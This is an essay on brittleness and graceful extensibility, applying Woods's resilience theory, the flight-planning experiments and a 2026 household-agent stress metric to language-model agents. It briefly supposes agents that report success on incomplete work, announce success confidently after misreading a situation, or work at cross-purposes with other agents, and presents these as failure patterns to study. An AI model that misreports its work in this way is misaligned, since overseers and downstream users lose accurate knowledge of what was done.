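# Brittleness and graceful extensibility at the limits of language-model agents' competence

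## What it means for automation to be brittle

In the study of automated systems, brittleness is a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system past the boundary of what it can handle. The term comes from materials science. Glass carries a growing load with no visible change and then shatters, while mild steel bends first. Similarly, a diagnosis program or route planner can work reliably on every case its designers anticipated but be nearly useless on cases slightly beyond them. The idea belongs to cognitive systems engineering, a field that took shape in the early 1980s around the work of Erik Hollnagel and David Woods. The field studies the mental work that people and machines do together, such as monitoring a power plant, finding a fault or planning a flight. Its researchers hold that every automated system has a boundary to what it can handle, and that people have to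 compensate when events cross it.

Whether this is true of language-model agents is an open question. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. A language-model agent is such a model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take an action, receive the result and choose the next action. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and memory, manages the context and sets the rules for stopping. For example, a company might ask an agent to find out why its nightly billing run keeps failing. The agent reads the logs, runs a command, edits a program and tests it, and continues until the run succeeds or the harness stops it. Older automation did one job by following rules that somebody had written down. An agent of this kind has no written list of situations and can often do something sensible with a problem nobody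 planned for, so conclusions about older automation may not apply to it.

### People and machines as one system

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods asked how well a diagnostic program and its user perform together, whereas people who build such programs normally ask how often the program is right. He defined a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and modify its actions. People are cognitive systems, and some machines may be. A person and a machine working together form another, called a joint cognitive system, in which the performance of the whole is what matters.

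Woods illustrated the idea with a hypothetical expert system, a program that stores specialists' knowledge and applies it to cases. The user opens a session, the program asks for data, the user fetches them, the program offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. Woods argued that this design uses the person, who is nominally in charge, as an interface between the machine and the world, to gather data and filter out the machine's bad answers. Designers had given some thought to the data gathering but left the filtering unsupported.

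Filtering the machine's answers is hard. The person is responsible for the outcome but in practice can only accept or reject what the machine offers. Woods predicted that some users would always find grounds to reject, while others would stop overriding the machine because the consequences of a mistaken override were too serious. He called this a responsibility-authority double bind. Filtering also takes expertise, which people may lose, or never acquire, once the machine does the work. Woods suggested treating the person as a signal detector with two parameters. Sensitivity is how well the person tells right answers from wrong ones, and the response criterion is how much evidence the person wants before accepting an answer. Researchers at the time knew very little about what affects either.

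Woods also quoted a complaint about the circuit-design software of the time. The program does the whole layout by itself but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer doesn't know why the program put things where it did, so they have to think through the entire problem from the beginning. Woods concluded that when the coupling is this poor, the person and the machine together might do no better than the machine alone, and possibly worse. Someone who gives a language-model agent an afternoon's work and reviews the result at the end is in much the same position as that engineer.

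### Envelope, boundary and surprise

In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), Woods later set out terms for what happens at the limits of any system, whether human, mechanical or mixed. Every system has an envelope, a limited range of performance. An automated system's competence envelope is the range of situations it can handle acceptably in its current form. Woods says this range is always limited because resources are finite and the environment varies.

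The boundary is the zone where a system stops performing as it does within its envelope. It can be sharp or blurred, and it can move. People never know exactly where it lies, and Woods adds that those with a stake in a system easily become overconfident about it.

A surprise is an event that does not fit the system's model of its situation. How often an event happens does not directly determine whether it is a surprise. In the billing example, a disk failure that happens once in ten years is not a surprise, because the company has a tested recovery procedure for it. But when a clerk corrects certain records by hand every Friday in a way that no document mentions, the correction is a surprise even though it happens every week.

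Two imaginary systems show why an average success rate is a poor guide to brittleness. Each system's cases are divided into ten equally large bands by how far they depart from ordinary conditions, and the table gives the percentage of cases that each system handles successfully.

| Band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloping system | 98 | 96 | 94 | 90 | 86 | 80 | 74 | 68 | 60 | 54 | 80 |
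| Cliff-edged system | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 6 | 2 | 80 |

The average is the sum of wᵢpᵢ over the bands, where wᵢ is the share of cases in band i and pᵢ is the success rate there. Brittleness is how fast pᵢ falls from one band to the next, which the average does not show. The sloping system never loses more than 8 points between adjacent bands, while the cliff-edged system loses 93 between bands 8 and 9. Someone who tested both only on bands 1 to 8, the cases people expect, would score the sloping system at 86% and the cliff-edged system at 99%, and would buy the cliff-edged one. If half of all cases later came from bands 9 and 10, the sloping system would succeed 71% of the time and the cliff-edged system about 52%.

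The sloping system also gives a supervisor warning, because people notice when failures rise from one case in fifty to one in five, as they have by band 6. The cliff-edged system fails once in a hundred cases right up to the edge, so its failure rate gives no warning.

The same numbers show how brittleness differs from a lack of robustness, which is the ability to absorb disturbances that were anticipated and modelled. If engineers studied band 9 and raised the cliff-edged system to 99% there, its average would climb from 80% to 89%. The system would be more robust, but it would still have a cliff, now between bands 9 and 10 and slightly higher than before. Woods treats the opposite of brittleness as graceful extensibility, a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when surprise challenges its boundary. A gentle slope is not enough for this, because an extensible system would change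 how it works, while the sloping system only gets worse slowly.

### Failures that look like brittleness

People use the word loosely of language models, for almost any disappointing failure. At least four other things deserve their own names.

Low ability is the simplest problem to distinguish from brittleness. A system that succeeds 30% of the time in ordinary conditions has no strong performance to lose, and its users soon notice that it performs poorly. A system must be competent before it can be brittle, and brittleness is dangerous partly because users come to trust a competent system.

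Random unreliability is failure that does not depend on the case. Language models usually pick each next word partly by chance, so an agent may solve a problem once and fail the identical problem the next time. A system that succeeded 80% of the time in every band of the table would also average 80%, but with no cliff edge. Repeated attempts help with random failures but do little for a system working beyond its competence. Five independent attempts at 80% each will include at least one success more than 99.9% of the time, which is very useful if somebody can recognise the successful one. Five attempts at 2% each, the cliff-edged system's rate in band 10, will include a success about 10% of the time.

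Uneven ability means that a model does some kinds of task better than others. It might draft a sound contract and then miscount the clauses. Unevenness alone is not brittleness, because if the pattern is stable, people can learn it and do the counting themselves. But it makes the limits of the model's ability harder to guess, because people judge one another's abilities from samples and expect someone who can do a hard task to manage a related easy one.

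Sensitivity to wording is the property most easily confused with brittleness, and writers on machine learning often call it by that name. A system is sensitive to wording when two descriptions of the same situation lead to different results. Brittleness in the engineering sense concerns changes in the situation itself, such as a storm that moves, a database with a new format, or a fault that no manual covers. The two can overlap in practice, since an agent learns about much of its world through text, and an unfamiliar phrasing may itself be the unexpected change.

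A single failure in the field rarely shows whether the cause was randomness, sensitivity to wording, unevenness across tasks, or brittleness. An experimenter can distinguish them by varying one thing at a time. Running an identical case many times exposes randomness, and rephrasing it exposes sensitivity to wording. Changing the kind of task under ordinary conditions shows unevenness. To find brittleness, the experimenter keeps the task the same and makes the conditions gradually stranger, watching for the point where the success rate drops.

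### Two early studies

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system to diagnose faults in an electromechanical device. The program directed the search, and the technicians took the measurements it requested and reported the results, a design Woods had criticised two years earlier. The sessions repeatedly departed from the path the designers had planned. Technicians met situations outside the program's competence, special conditions, instructions that omitted something they needed, and data-entry errors from which they had to recover. Handling these took knowledge and initiative that the design had not allowed for, and technicians who took an active part in the diagnosis did better than those who passively followed the program's directions. The study covered only one program on one device, so it does not show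 how common such departures are elsewhere, but it does show that they arose there in the ordinary course of the work.

If people are expected to compensate for a machine's brittleness, it matters how the machine affects them. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, tested the usual "safety valve" of having a person make the final decision. In their study, 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots used three versions of a flight-planning tool. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had already described in detail an experiment with 30 pilots and the same three designs.

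The task was to replan a flight already in the air when bad weather lay ahead. Ten pilots sketched routes on a map, leg by leg, while the computer worked out fuel, arrival times and altitudes. Ten more could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The remaining ten had all these functions, and the computer also showed them its own suggestion as soon as a case opened. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and each worked through the same four cases in the same order.

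Layton and colleagues built the third case around a weakness in the program, which treated the weather forecast as fact when it searched for routes. A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio was two minutes past take-off, with thunderstorms scattered over a wide area and some cloud tops well above the aircraft's ceiling. Under its default limits of no turbulence and no rain, the computer proposed an eastern route between two large, severe storm cells, in a region where summer storms are known for growing with little warning. A better western route was available. One in ten pilots using the sketching version finally chose the eastern route, compared with three in ten of those who could ask for suggestions and four in ten of those who received one automatically.

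In the third case, an exact test on one in ten against four in ten gives a p-value of about 0.3, so that case by itself proves little. In the first case, nine of ten pilots in each of the two groups with computer suggestions took the computer's route, compared with two of the ten who sketched their own. That difference is significant at the 0.004 level, but the computer's route was a reasonable one. The pilots' data are thus strong evidence that a machine's suggestion steers experienced people, but weaker evidence that it steers them into bad plans. From the whole study, which included dispatchers, Smith and colleagues concluded that an early recommendation affects how people assess the situation and weigh alternatives, and that a poor one can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

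Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation for the pilots' errors. In the third case, nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions explored more than one class of route in detail, compared with five of the ten sketchers. Several of the pilots with suggestions drew up the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for its last third, rejected it on that ground alone, and fell back on the computer's plan without examining it as critically. In the first case, by contrast, choosing each leg by hand made the sketchers zoom in. The close view showed how near the storm was, and they began to wonder whether the forecast was right.

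The results do not justify removing the automation, because sketchers also chose poor routes. In the second case, four of ten sketchers chose a route that used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer, three of them without looking at the winds. In the third case, one sketcher went around the storm to the east and burned 24% more fuel than the sensible route needed. Another reached the bad eastern route without any suggestion. In *Weasel*, a report on a military planning tool, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder later summarized the flight-planning work similarly: the tool raised average performance but occasionally made some users perform worse, and the harm seemed smaller when people had explored the problem before they saw the computer's answer.

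### Right for another world

In the third case, the failure occurred without any component breaking. Given the forecast, the program searched correctly and found a route that met its limits. The eastern route would have been a good one if summer forecasts were always accurate, but they are not.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had warned of this in the 1950s and 1960s. He compared automatic machines to the magic in folk tales, which is literal-minded and grants a wish exactly as spoken, whatever the speaker meant. In *The Monkey's Paw*, a story Wiener liked to cite, a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Cognitive systems engineers later made the warning more precise. A literal-minded machine cannot detect whether its model of the world fits the world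 it is in, so it may do the right thing for a different world.

This kind of failure is harder to notice than an ordinary malfunction. A broken sensor can trip an alarm, but a sound calculation based on a false premise contains no error for an alarm to detect, and its output looks like any other. The pilots saw a tidy route on a map, with fuel and arrival time worked out. Someone has to notice that the premise is false, and a person who knows Texas thunderstorms has a chance of doing so.

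### The argument and its rival

The older research supports an argument in five steps:

1. Every system has a finite competence envelope.
2. Events outside that envelope keep coming.
3. The machine neither adapts out there nor recognises that it is there.
4. Its failures there are abrupt, costly and hard to see.
5. People must therefore extend the system past its boundary.

The first premise has two grounds. The first is that designers have limited knowledge. Hoffman and Woods (2005) argued that anyone's knowledge of a domain is bound to be incomplete and somewhat simplified, including that of the people who create new technologies. Smith and colleagues listed the ways this ignorance gets into a machine: designers fail to anticipate a scenario, knowingly use an oversimplified model to save money or time, misjudge how the system will behave, or make a mistake in building it. This ground is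 weaker for language models, because their makers never write out a model of flight planning or billing that could be too simple. The second ground is that resources are finite and the environment changes, which applies however the system was made. A trained model has finite training data, finite memory and a fixed budget of steps in its harness.

Woods treats the second premise as a general principle, writing that every system, however successful, experiences events that fall outside its boundaries. The technicians' sessions of 1987 are a modest example, but the storm in the third flight-planning case is not, because the experimenters chose it for its difficulty. We can learn how often surprises occur in a given line of work only by observing that work.

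The argument depends most on the third premise, which makes two claims, one of which could be true without the other. A machine might fail to adapt but still stop and call for help, which would be inconvenient but seldom disastrous. Most expert systems of the 1980s could do neither. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that such programs concentrated on a single task and that their representations often did not specify the limits of their knowledge. A program without a record of those limits cannot check whether an unfamiliar case falls outside them. But people built those programs that way, and it does not follow that every machine must have the same flaw. Woods does not think so either, and in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* he raises the prospect of designing systems, including ones with new autonomous capabilities,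 that can stretch at their boundaries.

The fourth premise treats failure as abrupt, costly and invisible, but a failure can have one of these properties without the others. An agent that crashes with an error message has failed abruptly but visibly. One that reports success on a billing run that omitted two hundred customers has failed invisibly and at a cost, and perhaps gradually.

Woods states the fifth premise as an empirical finding. Systems as designed are more brittle than their owners realise, yet they fail less often than that brittleness would suggest, because people in various roles adapt to fill the gaps. *Making Brittle Technologies Useful* (Rayo, Smith and colleagues, 2017), a panel paper covering aviation, ground transport, energy and finance, likewise emphasises human-centred design for anomalous cases. The "therefore" is still premature, because the first four premises imply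 only that something outside the machine must extend it or the failure must run its course. They do not establish that a person must do the extending. A second machine with different limits might suffice, and the flight planners show that having a person in the loop is not always enough.

The rival view disputes the third premise. Woods describes it as the belief that the next advance in AI, algorithms or control theory will escape brittle limits, and he replies that examples of collapse keep appearing. That is a fair answer to a promise engineers have made many times, but it is less decisive against the version that concerns language-model agents. That version holds that people stretch a brittle system by drawing on general knowledge, reading the situation, trying something else when the first attempt fails, and asking somebody. Earlier machines had none of these abilities, so their record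 is evidence only of what happens without them. An agent with enough of them would do its own stretching. For example, the route planner had no means of assessing whether a forecast was reliable, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about unreliable forecasts.

A defender of the older view can accept all this and reply that a system's ability to adapt also has limits. An agent that copes with a new database format may still misjudge when its adaptations have stopped working. On this view, a more capable agent handles more cases, but its performance drops just as sharply at its limits, as with the cliff-edged system after the engineers had repaired band 9. Failures become rarer, people check less, and the remaining failures are the hardest to spot.

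Average scores cannot distinguish the two views, for the reason shown in the table. A better test is to give an agent a task in its ordinary form, then again with something changed, such as a tool that returns wrong results or a rule that no longer holds, and measure how far its success rate falls. If the rival view is right, the fall should shrink as agents become more able, even for kinds of change that nobody trained them on. If greater ability only moves the limit, the fall should stay about as steep but begin further out.

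The record of an agent's steps is a second kind of evidence. After the first sign that it has misread the situation, an agent may revise its plan, or it may repeat the old approach with small variations until the harness stops it. It may lower its stated confidence, stop or ask for help before the damage is done, or it may announce success. For the rival view to be right, agents must normally respond to surprise with revision and timely doubt, without a person prompting them. Frequent repetition and confident false reports would support the third premise, as would an agent that ignored an anomaly during the task but could describe it accurately when asked.

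The work people do around an agent is easy to overlook. If an agent in daily use rarely fails, this may be because it is capable or because engineers restart it, reword its instructions, handle unusual cases themselves and correct its output before anyone downstream sees it. Comparing the agent's results with and without that help would show how much of the adaptation is the agent's own.

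## What graceful extensibility means and how it might be measured

We need an account of what adapting at a boundary involves before we can tell how much of the adaptation is an agent's own. In his 2006 chapter *Essential Characteristics of Resilience*, Woods wanted "resilience" to mean how well a system handles disruptions that its existing mechanisms for adapting do not cover. He warned against equating it with adaptability, because all systems adapt, though some do so too slowly for anyone to notice. He later called resilience in this sense graceful extensibility, and published a theory of it in 2018.

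### Finite resources and continuing change

The theory assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe*, a blog post on the theory, concedes that both assumptions sound banal but argues that designers keep forgetting them. Teams tell themselves that they will build the system properly next time, but they will again be short of time and people, and the system will again change in ways that nobody predicted.

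Woods listed surprise as a third property in an earlier course, but it is not one of the assumptions here. Surfing Complexity suggests that he dropped it because it follows from the other two. It nearly does, but surprise also requires some changes to be of a kind that the system does not model. Demand on an electricity grid, for example, changes all the time, but mostly in daily and yearly cycles that its operators know well, and a system with finite resources could handle that sort of change forever without surprise. Changes that the system does not model are very likely in a hospital and much less likely in a game of chess.

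The theory treats a complex system as a network of adaptive units. A unit can be a person, a team, a machine or an organisation, and the network has layers because organisations contain teams and teams contain people. Each unit has some adaptive capacity, the potential to adjust what it does when conditions change. Its capacity for manoeuvre is the room it still has to respond to upcoming events. A unit is saturated when current demands have used up that room.

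Woods illustrates the idea with hospital emergency departments. In 2008, he, Wears and colleagues had studied how these departments adapt to changing patient loads, including the extreme case of a mass-casualty event. Suppose a department has 20 staffed treatment bays and 14 are occupied (the numbers here are invented). It has used 70% of its capacity and has room for six more patients. That is plenty if three patients are expected in the next hour, but far too little if a coach has crashed and 40 casualties are on their way. The risk of saturation depends on how the remaining capacity compares with what current and upcoming events will need, so it can rise sharply before any casualties arrive.

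Woods uses this comparison to define brittleness a second way, as having too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. The ordinary definition describes a collapse, so it applies only when performance falls, whereas the second could apply to a department at six o'clock, while everything still looks normal.

### The ten proto-theorems

Woods derives ten statements, which he calls proto-theorems, from the two assumptions. He argues for them in words, without formal proofs. The first group concerns managing the risk of saturation.

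1. Every unit's capacity to adapt is finite, so every unit has a limit to what it can handle.
2. Events beyond that limit will occur, and will go on occurring.
3. Every unit therefore risks saturation. It needs to recognise when its limit is near, and it needs some means of extending its capacity when that happens.

The second group is about networks of units.

4. No unit can have enough capacity to handle everything alone, so units have to work together.
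5. Neighbouring units can enlarge or shrink the room that a unit has. A ward that takes patients early frees bays in the emergency department, and a ward that refuses them keeps the bays full.
6. When the pressures on a unit change, so do the trade-offs it faces. If the ambulance service starts to insist on quick handovers, the department has to weigh speed at the door against attention to the patients already inside.

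Woods calls the third group outmanoeuvring constraints. It describes what limits a unit's performance and its knowledge.

7. A unit performs differently near saturation than it does far from it, so it needs one kind of adaptive capacity for ordinary variation and another for surprise.
8. Every unit has only a local view, from its own position in the network.
9. Any single view is bound to be limited. It reveals some things and hides others, so units need to compare views.
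10. A unit's model of its own capacity, and of other units' capacity, drifts away from the truth, so the unit must keep working to correct it.

The seventh statement distinguishes two kinds of adaptive capacity, which *Expect the Unexpected*, a paper on robot failures and the people around the robots, calls base and extended. Base capacity handles well-modelled changes far from saturation, and its aim is efficiency. Most current robots have mainly this kind. Extended capacity, or graceful extensibility, enlarges a unit's room for manoeuvre when it nears saturation, and its aim is to maintain performance. The two kinds interfere with each other, and Woods holds that graceful extensibility trades off against optimality. For example, a manager who wants the department to run at full efficiency sees six empty bays as waste.

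The ten proto-theorems are not equally informative. The first is almost impossible to deny and rules out very little. The fifth can be tested and could turn out false in a particular case, since a researcher can check whether a neighbour's behaviour changes how much demand a unit can handle. The fourth is easy to read too much into. Working together extends a hospital's limit but does not remove it, because the hospital and all its neighbours together are also a unit, which has a limit by the first proto-theorem.

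The first two proto-theorems are also the first two premises of the argument about automation, and the tenth is a milder version of the claim that a machine does not recognise when it is beyond its competence. The argument's fifth premise goes further than the theory, which does not require the neighbour that extends a unit to be a person. Woods (2019), in *Essentials of resilience, revisited*, later added initiative and reciprocity to the things that separate resilient performance from brittle collapse. These demand a lot of any kind of neighbour, which has to act without waiting for an order and give up some of its own room to manoeuvre for a unit that may do the same for it later.

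### Five meanings of resilience

Writers use "resilience" in so many senses that readers can't tell from the word alone which one is meant. Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues (2023), in *A resilience glossary shaped by context*, cite a review that compared 251 definitions. Unlike Woods, they doubt that resilience has a true opposite. In 2015 Woods reduced the many senses to four concepts: rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability. Engineers also often speak of graceful degradation, the concept people most easily mistake for graceful extensibility. The coach crash can illustrate all five.

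Rebound is the return to normal after a disturbance. By noon on Wednesday the department has cleared its backlog and waiting times are back to an hour. Rebound is easy to measure, but it leaves out what happened during the night. A department that treated all 40 casualties and one that turned half of them away could be back to normal at the same time. *Government Actions and Their Relation to Resilience in Healthcare*, a study of hospitals in Australia and Canada during the COVID-19 pandemic, warns that thinking of resilience as rebound may lead a hospital to concentrate on recovery after a disturbance, while thinking of it as graceful extensibility favours work on brittleness beforehand.

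The department is robust to a road accident with 15 casualties because it has a plan for one, which includes a list of staff to call in, extra blood and ten folding beds. If 15 casualties arrive, the plan works and the other patients hardly notice, but the plan doesn't cover 40.

Graceful degradation is an orderly decline. When 40 casualties arrive from the crash, the staff still treat the most urgent cases first. Waits grow from one hour to three and then to six, and people with sprained wrists wait longest. Performance falls gradually, like that of the sloping system in the earlier table, but the department doesn't change how it works.

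A department with graceful extensibility changes how it works. Woods describes this as a move into a new regime of performance that brings in new resources, responses, relationships and priorities. The outpatient clinic next door becomes a treatment area, and a senior surgeon sorts patients at the ambulance entrance. Wards accept patients before their tests are complete, and a hospital across town takes the minor injuries. The hospital postpones planned operations, and doctors give each patient only the treatment needed to survive until morning. By eight o'clock the department can care for 45 people, although it still has 20 bays.

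Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep doing this over many cycles of change. Surfing Complexity's *Plus c'est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021) highlights Woods's requirement that such a system be able to "adjust how it adapts". The department's methods for a coach crash depend on a second hospital having spare beds. In a pandemic that hospital is full too, so a department that can extend itself in only one way will fail. Repeated stretching also wears down the people or resources it relies on. *The rise of resilient healthcare research during COVID-19*, a review of empirical studies, reports that the need for constant short-term adaptation fell on front-line staff, who became physically and emotionally exhausted over time.

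### Three ways adaptation breaks down

Woods names three patterns by which a system loses its graceful extensibility. He and Branlat introduced them in 2011 with examples from urban firefighting. The applications to language-model agents below extend the theory and are not findings about agents.

Decompensation occurs when disturbances grow and spread faster than a system can respond, until it has no responses left. Performance can look steady for a long time because the system works harder and harder to maintain it. Anticipation protects a system from decompensation. Fire commanders, for example, hold some crews in reserve, because a commander who asks for more only when the need is certain has asked too late.

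An agent can run out of steps and context. The harness may allow it 200 steps, and the model can attend to only so much text at once. Suppose the agent repairing the nightly billing run meets a series of small errors and fixes each one with a few retries, which fill its context with log output. After 180 steps it has fixed every error so far, and a supervisor who looks only at completed repairs sees good progress. Then the agent finds that the customer table is corrupt. Repairing it would take 60 steps, but the agent has only 20 left, and the early instructions on how to restore the table may no longer be in its context.

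Units work at cross-purposes when each does something sensible for its own goals that makes matters worse for the others. Two fire crews on opposite sides of a building can push the fire towards each other with their hoses. Woods points to a study of hospital patients who wait in the emergency department for a bed elsewhere. Each hospital unit protects itself from saturation, which sometimes leaves other units with less room. The remedy is skill at synchronising across roles and levels.

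Companies that run several agents could see the same pattern. For example, one agent might keep a database fast by slowing down any program that sends too many requests. When a billing agent's requests start failing, it sends more, so the first agent slows it further. Both agents are following their instructions well, but the bills do not go out. Examining either agent's record alone would probably not reveal the problem.

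A system gets stuck in outdated approaches when it continues with methods that used to work despite accumulating evidence that the world has changed. Woods's example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, before which an organisation under pressure to keep to its programme discounted signs that it was operating well outside its boundaries. A system can counter this failure through proactive learning, which means revising its model before a collapse forces it to.

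In an agent, this would look like the repetition described earlier. For example, the agent might decide in its third step that the billing run is failing because a password has expired. The logs later show that the login succeeds and that the bank has changed its file format, but the agent tries another password. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents behave like this, and how often.

These patterns need different remedies. A higher step limit would help the agent that ran out of steps, but it would give the agent with the wrong diagnosis more time to try passwords and the two agents in conflict more time to obstruct each other.

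### Measuring a capacity before anyone needs it

A sceptic can object that we recognise graceful extensibility only in hindsight. Researchers describe a hospital as extensible if it copes with a disaster and brittle if it collapses. The claim that extensible systems survive surprises is then true by definition and can't be tested.

The objection has some force. Woods writes that the key evidence comes from case studies, some in which graceful extensibility developed to compensate for growing brittleness and others in which it was undermined or exhausted and failure followed. Researchers who choose and interpret such cases usually know how they ended. Mentges and colleagues trace this difficulty to how resilience is defined. Some authors define it as the outcome after a disruption, which is much easier to assess, but most engineering authors define it as a capacity that a system has whether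 or not anything tests it.

To answer the sceptic, researchers would have to measure the capacity first and then check whether it predicts what happens. On an ordinary day, they could find out whether the wards have agreed to take patients early, whether anyone has authority to postpone operations, and how soon staff notice that the bays are filling. If hospitals that did well on these measures collapsed as often as the others, that would be evidence against the theory.

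One tool is the stress-strain model that Woods and Wreathall published in 2008. In materials science, a stress-strain plot shows how far a sample stretches as the load on it grows. At first the stretch is proportional to the load, then the material yields, and finally it breaks. For an organisation, demand replaces load, and stretch is how much the organisation changes the way it works to meet that demand. The analogy highlights the region between the end of routine operation and collapse, which is wide in an extensible system and missing in a brittle one. It is less convincing as a way to measure extensibility. A laboratory can measure load in newtons and stretch in millimetres, but there is no standard unit for how far a hospital has reorganised itself, and two observers might plot the same night at the hospital quite differently.

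Control engineering offers better-defined quantities. In a 2016 demonstration by Farjadian, Annaswamy and Woods, an aircraft's control system had to re-engage smoothly after an anomaly. Woods cites it as an example of an algorithm that enhances graceful extensibility, and he proposes the risk of saturation as a general quantity for managing brittleness. In an aircraft, saturation has a clear physical meaning because the elevator, the surface that tilts the nose up or down, can move only so far. If holding the aircraft level already takes 90% of that movement, only 10% is left for the next gust, and an instrument can show this before the gust arrives. This partly answers the sceptic, at least for machines whose limits are physical.

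For a language-model agent, the same quantity is harder to define. Steps, money and context can be counted, so an agent that has used 150 of 200 steps is 75% saturated by that measure. But the remaining 50 steps are of little use if the agent has run out of approaches to try, and nobody has a way to measure that. An agent with only ten steps left may also be safe if it knows whom to ask for help.

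Another approach is to cause small surprises on purpose. Woods reports that some organisations running large digital services do this, even during important periods of operation. Engineers inject a fault and watch whether people recognise it, coordinate, and stop it from spreading. Afterwards, they study what happened without assigning blame. The organisation expects the next real anomaly to differ from the last, so the exercise is meant to build general skills. Injecting faults tests a system in advance, but only against faults that somebody was able to think of.

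### A stress test for household agents

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) contains the most explicit attempt so far to quantify Woods's concepts for agents. The embodied agents in this study control simulated robots. The experimenters tested ten methods for building such agents on 400 household tasks, such as finding and carrying objects, and disturbed the runs by changing the physical surroundings or the wording of instructions. They set the severity of these disturbances, λ, on a scale from 0 to 1.

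For each family of tasks and each level of stress, the metric compares five results with a required minimum or a permitted maximum. Two are benefits: how far the agent progressed and how many parts of the task it completed. The other three are costs: the extra work of recovering from disturbances, the instability of the agent's behaviour, and its violations of safety constraints. Each comparison is a ratio that equals 1 when the agent just meets the requirement and falls below 1 when it fails. To be cautious, the metric uses an unfavourable quantile of the runs, so that a few very good ones cannot hide the bad ones. It then sorts the ratios from lowest to highest, averages the K lowest, and subtracts 1:

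M(λ) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K − 1

The result M(λ) is the operating margin at that level of stress, and the stress capacity λ* is the highest level at which the margin is still zero or more:

λ* = sup { λ ∈ [0, 1] : M(λ) ≥ 0 }

In an invented example with K = 2, the two lowest ratios at λ = 0.4 are 1.1 and 1.3, so the margin is 0.2. At λ = 0.6 they are 0.7 and 1.1, and the margin is −0.1. If the experimenters tested only at intervals of 0.2 and the margin stayed negative at higher values of λ, the stress capacity would be 0.4.

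The metric partly addresses the sceptic's objection, because it gives a number before deployment that could later prove to be a bad predictor. It also reveals differences that a success rate does not. Two of the methods, Reflexion and CoPAL, succeeded about equally often (56.3% and 55.8%), but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times as high. Stress capacity ranged from 0.21 for AgentEvolver to 0.85 for CoPAL.

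Because the formula averages ratios, a good ratio can make up for a bad one. If the safety ratio is 0.8 and the next lowest is 1.3, the margin is +0.05, although the agent has committed more violations than the limit permits. A stricter monitor for single runs uses only the lowest ratio and would register the failure. Stress capacity shows where the limit is, but not how steeply the margin falls beyond it. Two systems can have the same λ* even if one's margin declines slowly from 0.3 to zero and the other's stays at 0.3 and then drops suddenly. The full curve of M(λ) would distinguish them, so assessments of brittleness should start with the curve.

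Stress capacity and success rate are almost uncorrelated across the ten methods, with a correlation of about −0.05. CycleVLA succeeded in only 22.2% of tasks but had a stress capacity of 0.72, while SMART-LLM succeeded in 55.7% and had a stress capacity of 0.40. Stress capacity may capture something that success rates miss, but part of what looks like extensibility may also be low ability. A system that performs poorly in easy conditions has little to lose in hard ones, and it will keep meeting the required minimum if that minimum is low enough.

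A more important problem is that the metric may not measure graceful extensibility at all. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* explains the term as performance that declines gracefully and predictably once stress exceeds a system's capacity to adapt. In the terms used for the emergency department, that is graceful degradation. Woods's concept requires a change in how the system works, and the formula doesn't record whether an agent made one. Two of the five ratios may even penalise an agent for doing so, because recovery cost counts extra planning and movement, and the instability score rises with replanning. An emergency department that opened a clinic, moved surgeons to the door and rewrote its priorities within an hour would score badly on both.

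A stress that experimenters planned, such as a blocked doorway, can still surprise an agent that has never met it. Such tests are therefore worth taking seriously, especially the first time an agent faces them. But the score cannot show whether the agent coped by means it already had or found a new way of working. Also, once developers have seen the test, its stresses are no longer unmodelled.

The attempt to improve the scores shows the difference. Under high stress, the experimenters saw the agent's planner sometimes wait repeatedly or keep receiving nearly identical feedback without making progress. They added a monitor that detects such stalls and prompts the planner to take a productive action or end the run. Task completion in the stress tests rose from 83% to 92%, while recovery cost rose from 36.7 to 99.6. This useful repair made the agent more robust to stalls. It was the same kind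 of repair as raising the cliff-edged system to 99% in band 9, since engineers observed a failure, modelled it and extended the system to handle it. On balance, λ* measures how far an envelope reaches along a scale chosen in advance, which is closer to robustness, while the shape of M(λ) describes graceful degradation.

According to Woods, researchers who study graceful extensibility ask what systems draw on to stretch. A measure closer to his idea would start with that question. Experimenters could give an agent the same unfamiliar stress twice, once with only its usual resources and once with an extra one that it may use if it thinks of it, such as another tool, a colleague to consult or permission to postpone part of the job. The difference in stress capacity between the two runs would measure how much the agent gained by using the extra resource. If the agent ignored that resource, the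 difference would be zero, even if its score was high in both runs.

### Which unit is being extended

In the stall experiment, the agent's engineers, not the agent itself, did the extending. But if we count the engineers as part of the system, the system noticed a weakness, changed how it worked and performed better under stress, which looks much more like what Woods describes. The theory applies to units at every scale, so whether the experiment shows graceful extensibility depends on what we count as the unit.

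Suppose that at two in the morning the bank changes the file format it accepts and begins to reject the billing run's files. If the unit is the model alone, it can only read and produce text. It may infer the format change from an error message and propose a sensible response. Woods's new regime calls on responses, priorities, resources and relationships. A model can supply responses and priorities, but it cannot obtain resources or form relationships unless something connects it to them.

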